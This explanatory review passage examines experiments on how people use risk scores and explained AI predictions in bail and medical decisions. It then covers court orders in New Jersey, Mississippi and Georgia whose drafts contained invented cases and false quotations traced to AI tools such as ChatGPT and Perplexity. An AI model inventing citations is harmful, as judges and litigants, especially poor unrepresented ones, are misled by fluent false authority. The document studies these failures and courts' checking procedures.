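The social workers' visits suggest that these were good decisions. More than half of the screened-in cases whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher led to services for the family. Across all investigated cases, the share of families who received new services or were already receiving them rose from 37% before the county introduced the tool to 44% afterwards. That increase is weaker evidence, since other things may also have changed and nobody visits the families whom workers screen out.

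The workers may not have noticed the errors in the scores. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, reports that they could look up the correct family history in their own data systems. A worker who read the history and paid little attention to the score would have screened in the same families. Whether or not the workers noticed the fault, access to the correct records protected against it, as a well-chosen source might protect a physician from a wrong answer.

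In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs. Even the corrected score could be mistaken about a particular child. Workers could detect a miscalculated score by consulting the records, but they had no comparable way to detect a mistake in the corrected score until someone visited the family.

The same distinction applies to the Public Safety Assessment. A judge who sees "two earlier missed court dates" on the printout can ask the defence lawyer whether that is true, which might reveal a wrong entry. This is probably the most useful thing a list of factors can do in court. But if the entry is correct and the arrestee is an exception to the pattern, the list gives the judge no reason to doubt the score.

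## Explained predictions of reoffending: what experiments have tested

The Dane County trial could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score. Several experiments have varied the reasons given for predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend or break the terms of release. But their participants were laypeople, mostly recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

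### How to read a list of factor contributions

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a model on US court records to predict whether a released defendant would be rearrested before trial or miss a court date. The model used five facts: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions, and whether the defendant had missed court before. Its AUROC was 0.66, similar to that of instruments courts use. To explain a prediction, they calculated how much each fact had raised or lowered it.

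The calculation uses log-odds, a scale on which the contributions add up. A probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0 and anything lower becomes negative. In an invented example, a 23-year-old man faces a drug charge:

| Fact | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting point (average defendant, 30% risk) | −0.85 |
| Four earlier arrests | +0.30 |
| Aged 23 | +0.25 |
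| Drug charge | +0.15 |
| One earlier conviction | +0.05 |
| No missed court date | −0.35 |
| Total | −0.45 |

Log-odds of −0.45 correspond to a risk of 39%. Green and Chen rounded predictions to the nearest 10% and listed only facts that contributed more than 0.1 in either direction. Their display would therefore show a 40% risk for this man, list his arrests, age and charge as reasons for a higher score and his court attendance as a reason for a lower one, and leave out the conviction.

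The list, like the printout in Dane County, can reveal a wrong entry. Suppose the man did miss a court date, which would have contributed +0.45 instead of −0.35. With the other contributions unchanged, his risk would be 59%. A prosecutor who remembered the missed date could see from the list that the score was too low.

The list does not reveal that a relevant fact is missing. Suppose a quarter of the defendants with these five facts have started drug treatment, and 15% of those in treatment will violate the terms of release, compared with 47% of the rest. The average is still 39%, so all these defendants get the same score and the same list. A judge who learns that a defendant is in treatment should lower the estimate to 15%, but nothing on the list prompts the judge to ask. Because the list explains the whole score, the judge may assume it covers everything relevant about the defendant.

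### Explanations compared with a bare score

Green and Chen tested these lists in March 2019 on 1,156 laypeople. Each estimated the risk for 40 real defendants whose outcomes were on record. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

- no score;
- the score alone;
- the score already filled in as the participant's answer;
- the participant's own estimate first, then the score and a second estimate;
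- the score with a list of factors;
- the score, followed by feedback on what the defendant had actually done.

They graded each estimate with a formula that rewards honest probabilities:

Grade = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 40% therefore earns 0.84 if the defendant complied with them and 0.64 if not.

Participants averaged 0.750 with no score and 0.774 with the score alone, while the model averaged 0.803. Adding the list of factors made no significant difference compared with showing the score alone. The list could have had a small benefit that went undetected, since the gain of 0.008 from estimating first was only just significant.

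Feedback cancelled almost all the benefit of the score, lowering the average grade to 0.751. After seeing the first outcome, participants moved their estimates toward 0% and 100%, as if they should have known for certain. Extreme estimates get very low grades when they are wrong. If the defendant violates, an estimate of 0% gets a grade of 0, while an estimate of 30% gets 0.51.

To find out whether people relied on the model more when it was right, Green and Chen measured its influence on each estimate:

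Influence = (participant's estimate − unaided estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − unaided estimate)

The unaided estimate is usually the average of the estimates that people who saw no score gave for the same defendant. If that average is 30%, the model's estimate is 50% and the participant's is 40%, the influence is 0.5.

People relied on the model less when its prediction turned out to be better, whether they saw the list of factors or the score alone. In a parallel experiment, 732 laypeople predicted loan defaults, and those who saw the list relied on the model more when its prediction was better (p = 0.006). This was the only favourable result among ten combinations of task and display. If none of the displays had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would produce a p-value that low about 6% of the time.

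However, the test was close to impossible. The man in the example gets a score of 40% whether or not he later comes to court, and a participant cannot tell which will happen. Besides the five facts the model used, the profiles gave only the defendant's race and gender. The lists of factors did not lead to good judgement about individual scores, but the profiles contained hardly anything that could have supported it.

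The defendant's race affected participants' estimates. Among people who saw only the score, when it was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap was not statistically significant among people who also saw the list of factors, but they still tended to go above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants.

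Wrong advice is easier to define when the prediction is yes or no. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave 300 laypeople 50 cases each. Half the participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether people had a high income. Participants saw either no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a rule. The rule listed a few facts that were enough to determine the model's answer, whatever the other facts were.

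The model predicted reoffending correctly about 69% of the time. Participants were right 63.7% of the time without it, and seeing its predictions, with or without an explanation, did not change their accuracy significantly. On income, where the model was right 84% of the time, its predictions helped participants, but adding the explanatory rules brought no significant further benefit.

Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and seeing explanatory rules had no detectable effect on this. Among those predicting reoffending, ten of the 50 who saw only the model's predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but Alufaisan and colleagues had expected explanations to help more people outperform the model.

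They say that a lack of statistical power does not explain their null result, but this is true only of fairly large effects. Participants' accuracy varied by about nine points from person to person, so with 50 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. It could easily have missed a two-point improvement from an explanation.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) later tested other formats in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, which had 559 laypeople rate 30 defendants each. Some saw every factor that raised or lowered the score, and others saw only the strongest factor in each direction. Two more groups saw counterfactuals, which for the man in the example might show that five convictions would have made him high-risk. Different formats improved different things, such as how well people assessed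 the model's accuracy or calibrated their use of it, but no format improved all three of the accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's predictions.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar defendants

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a task people felt they knew something about, predicting reoffending, with one they didn't, predicting the main tree species in an area of forest. The first task had 782 lay participants and the second had 561 people. Each person made 32 predictions, answering once before seeing the model's prediction and again afterward. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds: the overall importance of each factor, each factor's contribution to the particular prediction, similar past cases, or counterfactuals.

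Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, and many of the explanations achieved none of these aims in the forest task. People therefore seem to need some background knowledge for an explanation to help them. But the unaided accuracy of 63.7% in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues suggests that people can feel familiar with crime without being good at predicting it.

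A model may also be used on defendants unlike those in its training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained a model on US bail records of defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on both that age group and younger defendants. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% on the older group to 55.0% on the younger one. The accuracy of unaided laypeople fell from 60.9% to 55.9%, so they were about as accurate as the model on younger defendants.

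Each of the three tasks had 1,296 lay participants. Two tasks involved reoffending or breaking the terms of release, and the third was to guess a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw a fixed display with the influential facts highlighted. Others could change a fact and see how the prediction changed, for example by moving a slider to make the defendant older.

This interactive version did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and it did not make participants less likely to agree with wrong predictions. Participants in the two crime tasks still found it more useful than the fixed display. It may also have drawn their attention to the wrong facts. In one crime task, people who had used it were more likely to name race and sex among the facts that had most influenced them. In the other, they named age and type of offence more often, and earlier convictions,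 one of the three most predictive facts, less often.

The slider illustrates a general limit of such tools. Someone who moves the age from 40 to 23 sees the predicted risk change smoothly, although the training data include no one under 25. The explanation is faithful to the model, but a warning about that gap would be more useful.

Liu and colleagues report that people agreed with the model's wrong bail predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. They suggest that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but the same pattern appeared among participants who never saw a prediction. Those participants can't have been catching the model's errors, so the pattern arose because they and the model made different mistakes about young defendants.

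For young defendants in the bail task, people who saw explained predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than people who had no AI help. This is evidence of overreliance, but the predictions alone could have caused it, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues' income task included such a group. People clearly did better with explained predictions than with no AI, and only the comparison with unexplained predictions showed that the explanations contributed little to the improvement.

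Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people at the University of Colorado Boulder to think aloud during the task. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuitions. One was puzzled that a violent charge counted as evidence that a defendant would keep the terms of release. The pattern may be real, since people facing serious charges might behave more carefully, but it looks like a mistake. An explanation can therefore lead people to reject a prediction for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

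### What experiments on judges have varied

In a vignette study with judges, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the case included risk assessment information. The information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one. Judges may have read the same risk as a reason for leniency toward the affluent defendant and for caution toward the poor one.

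That experiment varied whether judges had the risk information, not how it was explained. There is also no agreed correct sentence for a case, so the results can't show whether the judges accepted or rejected wrong advice. They do show that a risk assessment's effect on decisions can depend on facts outside the assessment, which an average over all defendants would hide.

The other studies of judges in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, including the Dane County trial, examine whether scores change decisions and when judges override them. None measures whether an explanation helps a judge reject wrong advice. The review was not a systematic search, and it left out tools that generate legal documents, so it may have missed such an experiment. It also offers no evidence on how judges respond to a language model's argument for detention.

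### Which lay findings could apply to judges

A list of factors has the same limits for judges as for other readers. A judge who sees only the five facts in the example can't tell the man in treatment from the others, because legal training can't supply a fact that the list omits. Legal training also can't make up for the model's lack of training data on some kinds of defendants.

Judges probably also tend to reject counterintuitive patterns. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the current charge was serious. A judge with that habit might well distrust a sound score if the explanation listed a violent charge as lowering the risk. They also cite vignette experiments in which judges neglected base rates and let irrelevant starting figures influence them, so legal training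 evidently doesn't remove ordinary errors of judgement.

Judges may not use every factor in a long list. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), also in the review, a simple rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If judges read explanations the same way, the order of the factors could matter more than whether the list is complete.

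Laypeople's failure to recognise bad scores is much harder to generalise to judges. The laypeople had little or nothing to check a score against, because the profiles contained few facts that the model lacked. Judges have much more information, and the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang seem to have used it well. Green and Chen hoped their list would stop people from counting a factor twice, and the list may work better for someone who has other facts to add. But more information could also make judges' decisions worse, if a vivid detail that predicts little led them to reject a good score.

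Accountability could make judges check predictions more or less carefully than participants in experiments do. Green and Chen paid at most five cents for a perfect estimate, while a judge may have to defend a decision in public or on appeal, which might encourage closer checking. But a judge who releases someone despite a high risk score can be blamed if that person commits a crime, and nobody learns whether a detained person would have committed one if released. A judge might therefore accept a wrong high score more readily than a wrong low one, and an explanation that lists factors would provide reasons to put on record. Liu and colleagues' participants had no such reason to prefer one error to the other.

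The experiments also don't show how much judges would follow a score. The participants were laypeople who only made predictions, so accuracy was their only aim. Green and Chen acknowledge that this leaves out much of what courts must consider, such as a defendant's right to challenge the evidence and to be treated as an individual.

A useful experiment would give judges full case files and plant errors that the file can reveal, such as another person's conviction in the defendant's record or a score that ignores a recent change in circumstances. Some judges would see only the score, and others would also see a list of the factors behind it. The list should help judges spot the wrong conviction, but it might not help them notice the omitted change and could even discourage them from looking for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection of wrong scores from 30% to 45%,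 researchers would need about 160 decisions on wrong scores in each group, if the decisions were independent. With four planted errors per judge, they would need about 80 judges in total for each kind of error, and more if some judges are consistently better at finding errors.

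## Invented citations in court orders

Judges in New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia have issued orders that contained invented cases or quotations, even though a legal citation gives the volume and page where a reader can find the case. A citation is therefore much easier to check than a score was for the laypeople who predicted reoffending, who had almost nothing to check it against.

An intern, a law clerk or a lawyer had written the draft for each of these judges, who may not have known that an AI system had supplied any of it. The clinicians in the experiments knew that the recommendations they were weighing came from an AI system.

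### Why readers trust a citation

"288 Ga. 274" means page 274 of volume 288 of the *Georgia Reports*. To write such a reference, an author once had to find the case or copy the reference from someone who had, so readers who didn't open the case could reasonably assume that somebody else had. Lawyers misread cases and mistyped page numbers, but they rarely made up a case.

Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) explains in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that language models predict the next piece of text and favour fluency over accuracy. A citation follows a fixed pattern of names, numbers and a year, so a model can write a convincing one without looking anything up. A reader who doesn't open it gets false assurance, because they trust that someone has checked the source when nobody has.

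Some invented citations could survive a careless search. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce appeal, Judge Watkins (2025) lists several from the husband's lawyer. One was *Miller v. Miller*, with references to two series of law reports. The second reference leads to a real criminal appeal involving someone named Miller. The lawyer also cited a non-existent *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2008, while the wife relied on a real case of the same name from 2015. A judge who vaguely remembered the name might have thought the invented case was familiar.

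### An intern's research in New Jersey

On June 30, 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reproduces part of their letter. The opinion said that courts had denied motions to dismiss in three cases where they had granted them. It also attributed many quotations to decisions that do not contain them.

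The quotations were plausible. According to an article on Xira, the opinion quoted *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* as calling executives' behaviour "classic evidence of scienter" (knowledge of wrongdoing). The case is real and discusses scienter, but it doesn't contain that phrase.

The judge withdrew the opinion the day after the letter. In October, Judge Julien Neals (2025) explained in response to questions from Senator Charles Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although both the judge and the law school prohibited it. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but an early draft had reached the public docket without that review. The judge has since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review.

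The defence lawyers found the errors, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits the judge with detecting them. The difference matters because the judge's own safeguards had failed, and the correction depended on an opponent with a reason to check.

The errors may not have changed the result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the corrected opinion, issued in late August, again refused to dismiss the suit. Neals says withdrawing the original opinion quickly avoided irreparable harm to the parties. But it had been public for more than three weeks, and the company's lawyers noted that the same problems were already being disputed in another securities case in New Jersey. Lawyers cite court opinions in other cases, so a false quotation in an opinion can spread in a way that a false line in a patient's file usually can't.

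### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On July 20, 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'* reports that his order named 12 plaintiffs, 11 of whom had never been plaintiffs in the case. The order also quoted phrases that were not in the state law, and relied on four people's sworn statements, which were not in the record.

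Both sides noticed the errors, according to Corder's *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (2025). The state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction two days after the order. The judge replaced the order the next day and removed the original from public view. He called the errors clerical and at first declined to explain them, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

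After Grassley asked about this order too, Judge Henry Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public information on the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out without the usual review. The errors are consistent with a missed review, since anyone who knew the case should have noticed the wrong plaintiffs.

But it doesn't fully explain the replacement order. Vance and Bose (2025) found in *AI ruling?* that the corrected version still cited a 1974 appeals case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which they could not locate. This case is not among the errors that Law&Crime quotes from the state's motion. Perhaps the judge's staff corrected the errors the lawyers had reported but did not look up the other citations.

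His new procedure should catch that kind of mistake. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently. Staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft, which they couldn't do if the case didn't exist. The attachments also show whether a draft has been checked, which might stop an early version from going out by accident.

Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that on October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled a later injunction the same judge had issued against the law and ordered the case reassigned.

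### Orders drafted by lawyers in Georgia

American judges often have the winning side's lawyer draft an order, which the judge then edits or signs. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because, after she had moved to Texas, her husband notified her only by publishing a notice. The court refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. According to the order, the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, prepared it. She had cited both cases in an earlier filing, so the judge had two chances to look them up.

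The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal. Lynch filed a brief that did not address them. Of its 15 citations, seven were to cases that did not exist and four were to cases unrelated to the point they were cited for. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum.

Watkins suspected generative AI but made no finding about who had put the cases in the order or whether software had invented them. The opinion notes that the share of bad citations was consistent with a Stanford study in which GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. This is weak evidence of AI use, because answering questions about rulings is a different task from writing a brief.

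The wife could easily have lost because she had not provided a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. She overcame that presumption by showing that the cited cases did not exist, which might have been much harder if the order had misused real cases instead.

Ten weeks after that ruling, another Georgia trial court made a similar mistake in a murder case. It denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted. In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) of the state's Supreme Court writes that the prosecutor admitted using AI to prepare the draft and her briefs without verifying the citations. The Supreme Court first listed nine citations in the order that were invented or did not support the point, then found at least two more.

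The judge may have edited the draft without catching the invented citations. Law&Crime reports that the prosecutor proposed a 37-page order and the judge issued a 33-page order. The Supreme Court cancelled the order and barred lawyers for either side from drafting its replacement. It also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months.

### Four questions about a citation

How much work it takes to verify a citation depends on what the reader wants to know:

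| Question | How to answer it | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the reference and the name | The two cases in the *Shahid* order |
| Does it contain the quotation? | Search the text of the opinion | The *Dang* quotation in the CorMedix opinion |
| How did the court rule? | Read the end of the opinion | The three misstated outcomes in the CorMedix opinion |
| Does it support the point? | Read the reasoning and compare the facts | The four irrelevant cases in Lynch's brief |

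Checking whether a cited case exists takes minutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) quotes a Michigan judge who looked up *Taylor v. Hott*, an immigration case that a government lawyer had cited. The cited page belonged to an opinion about commercial arbitration. The judge found no case of that name from the appeals court cited, and no federal case containing the quoted words.

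But checking that each cited decision existed would have missed most of the reported errors in the CorMedix opinion. Grassley (2025) lists three types of error: false quotations from the defendants, false quotations from court decisions, and misstated outcomes. The last two are errors about what real decisions say.

Deciding whether a case supports a point can take legal judgement. The four irrelevant cases in Lynch's brief were easy to reject because they did not discuss the subject. A case is harder to judge when it is on the right subject but has different facts, or when a later decision has narrowed it. CORA's physicians faced a similar problem with passages that matched the topic but not the answer, though they at least had the passage on the screen.

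A judge who knows the law can sometimes spot an invented case without searching for it. Lynch claimed lawyers' fees for the appeal and cited *Johnson v. Johnson*, which supposedly allowed them. Georgia courts had ruled for more than 30 years that the relevant statute does not cover fees for appeals, so an experienced judge would have been suspicious immediately. The invented *Miller v. Miller* supposedly upheld a published notice after a husband had tried and failed to find his wife. It was more dangerous because a real court might have ruled the same way.

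Checking a sample of citations is not enough to reliably catch invented ones. Suppose an order cites 20 cases, two of them invented, and a clerk looks up five at random. The chance of missing both is (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 55%. Looking up all 20 at three minutes each would take an hour and reveal both.

### What courts now require

On July 31, 2025, eight days after the two federal judges removed their faulty orders, the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI. It recommends that judges and staff independently verify everything an AI tool produces, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). It also warns against delegating decisions to AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose its use. These recommendations are temporary and do not bind state judges.

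In Georgia, Land urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because lawyers may have used AI to write them. A rule of the state's Supreme Court requires parties to check their filings for accuracy but does not prohibit the responsible use of AI. In *Judges On AI* (November 2026), Judge Matthewman was still advising other judges on how to vet their staff's use of AI.

There is no good evidence yet that these measures work. The New Jersey intern broke two existing bans, so putting a ban in writing may not achieve much by itself. Neals also notes that ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in, which makes a complete ban impractical. A rule requiring someone to open every cited case applies no matter how the citation got into the draft. But both federal judges already required a review that would probably have caught the errors, and both drafts were issued without it. Courts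 therefore need both a good checking procedure and a way to stop unchecked drafts from being issued.

The *Payne* order is a discouraging sign, since the trial judge issued it after *Shahid* became public in the same state, but one case isn't enough to tell whether such errors are becoming less common.

### What the counts leave out

Far more of the reported errors come from lawyers and self-represented litigants than from judges. Willison (2025) reports in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* that the AI Hallucination Cases database grew from 116 cases on May 25, 2025 to 168 on July 3. All six opinions in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) concerned filings by the parties, four by lawyers and two by self-represented litigants. The post acknowledges that a person rather than an AI tool might have made some of the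 errors.

These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate for judges or lawyers, because nobody knows how many orders or briefs involved AI, and the counts include only errors that somebody caught. If the counts doubled, it could mean that errors had become more common or that more people were looking for them.

Detection also depends on whether the losing side can check the citations. CorMedix had lawyers who could compare the opinion with the cases it cited. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist whom Willison quotes, worries about a busy judge signing one side's draft order when the other side is a poor litigant who has no lawyer and doesn't know enough to spot a fake case. Such an order might never reach an appeals court.

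Reported incidents probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A search can show that a cited case doesn't exist. But if an AI-written draft overstates what a real case decided, the losing side may argue that the judge misread the law, and the error looks like an ordinary legal disagreement.

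## Interfaces that make the expert decide, check or compare

After the faulty order in Mississippi, the judge told his staff to print every cited case and attach it to the draft. The rule changes only what people do with the AI tool's output. Several research teams have built similar steps into software, such as making people answer before they see the advice or showing them evidence for a rival answer. Most hoped to reduce overreliance, but few designed an experiment that could show whether they had.

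### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely study each explanation, that they instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations improves this impression. They therefore tried cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine. These functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, interrupt a quick judgement as someone makes it.

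The 199 participants were laypeople. For each photograph of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. It was right on three-quarters of the meals. On the rest it missed the main source of carbohydrate, an error participants could catch by comparing its list with the photograph.

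Some participants had no AI, and some saw the explained advice immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. The other three displays were forcing functions:

- The advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- The participant answered first, then saw the advice and could revise.
- The participant waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues report the figures for wrong advice and for all meals. The figures for right advice are approximate, calculated from these.

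| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same meals) | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Explained advice, shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Explained advice with a forcing function | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing functions more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than with no AI. They also reduced the share of people who removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly suggested, from 64% to 48%. Average accuracy barely changed, because people also seem to have accepted good advice slightly less often. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing functions would raise average accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable AI, they would still reduce accepted errors but would lower average accuracy somewhat.

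The results were weaker for the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI's advice was wrong, 3% of answers were fully correct if the advice appeared immediately and 9% with a forcing function, compared with 18% without AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no basis for choosing among them.

The main drawback of the forcing designs was lower acceptance. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Average trust and liking were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted a system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between these designs.

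When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. It rose from 3% to 6% among the rest, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier step of picking the ingredient.

### Reference images for chest X-rays

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes software designed to help physicians check an AI's diagnosis. Beside the patient's X-ray and the diagnosis, it shows four X-rays that other physicians have labelled with the same diagnosis. The physician then judges whether the patient's X-ray resembles them.

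The test involved 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists and others from fields such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each of four displays, by choosing from 14 options. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
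| Diagnosis with optional heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four reference images | 69% | 27% |

The reference images may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily (57% to 81% with the images and 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone). The images made no visible difference when the diagnosis was wrong, but that comparison rests on about 69 decisions per display, and the confidence interval with the images is wide (12% to 43%).

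Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the overall accuracy with reference images, but that was the accuracy when the advice was correct. Accuracy over all the X-rays was about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone.

They also interpret the drop in accuracy after wrong advice in two ways, as a sign that physicians fell back on their own expertise and that they trusted the AI too much. But much of the drop may simply reflect harder cases, since physicians without AI also did 21 points worse on the X-rays that the AI got wrong (first row of the table). Physicians got only 24% of these X-rays right unaided, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change, as with the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment.

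All four images illustrate the AI's diagnosis, a weakness in the design that a larger trial wouldn't remove. If the AI wrongly reports fluid around the lungs, the physician sees four examples of fluid and may notice that the patient's X-ray looks different, but gets no example of the patient's actual condition.

### Evidence for two rival answers

An interface can avoid this problem by showing examples of both answers. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. This was the deliberately slowed interface that Ud Din and colleagues counted among their two positive safety results. For each X-ray:

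1. The doctor recorded a diagnosis.
2. The software showed the two most similar past X-rays with the same diagnosis as the doctor's, and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis.
3. The doctor kept or changed the answer.

The software never gave an opinion. Doctors corrected 11 of the 61 diagnoses that were wrong at first (18%) and abandoned five of the 227 that were right (2%). That ratio is favourable, but only 16 of 288 decisions changed. Ud Din and colleagues call the resulting rise in accuracy, from 78.8% to 80.9%, significant, but the original paper gives a p-value of 0.53. A test that accounts for the same doctors reading the same X-rays twice gives about 0.21, which is still easily compatible with chance.

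Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six residents did, although the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents had fixated on their first answers.

The software made no recommendation, so the experiment did not measure whether doctors would rely too much on wrong advice. This design avoids overreliance but also gives up the benefit of good recommendations, which can outweigh the risk. In the brain MRI experiment described earlier, an AI's predictions alone raised neurosurgeons' accuracy by about five points.

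The same group then tested software that offers support for both answers. They call this format "judicial" because the doctor weighs two opposing explanations, as a judge weighs two sides, but it has nothing to do with courts. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes the experiment, in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists again looked for fractures in 18 X-rays. After recording a diagnosis, each doctor saw two heatmaps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture, and could then revise the diagnosis.

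The heatmaps were meant to persuade. Fregosi says such arguments need not be factual, so this approach gives up on faithful explanations and relies on the doctor to compare two competing arguments. Accuracy was no worse than without help, and it improved among experienced clinicians, though the improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors became slightly more confident without a clear gain in accuracy. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that comparing two arguments may have been too much mental work for them. Of all participants, 57% rated the format as useful.

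Cabitza and colleagues also suggest that the format may reduce automation bias. That could be true, but they compared it with unaided reading, which involves no automation bias, and not with a single recommendation. Fregosi has planned a study that makes the second comparison by showing clinicians and medical students either two rival diagnoses or one recommendation that is right 80% of the time. She expects the single recommendation to produce higher accuracy. This seems likely on average, because participants who see two equally forceful arguments can't tell which answer the system rated as more probable. A student who can't judge between the arguments would be right about half the time, but could be right 80% of the time by following a single recommendation.

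Fregosi also cautions that, in an earlier study by the group, misleading explanations made decisions worse even when the AI's recommendation was right. This could be a problem for the judicial format, because one of its two heatmaps always supports the wrong answer.

Contrastive explanations can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had an AI explain how its choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 participants, this improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. Measuring only how accurate people are with the AI's help would miss this benefit. Better skills might matter in jobs like the Polish endoscopists',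 whose unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced, although skills gained in one experiment may not last through months of routine use.

### Splitting the advice by data source

Many medical AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood tests, into one recommendation. The physician may want to know when the scan and the blood tests point to different diagnoses. The preprint *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether showing such disagreements helps people catch errors.

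The study's participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria, not clinicians. They had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and then from both together. Everyone saw the combined recommendation, and half also saw the two separate assessments. Within each of these two groups, half saw written explanations.

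| | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
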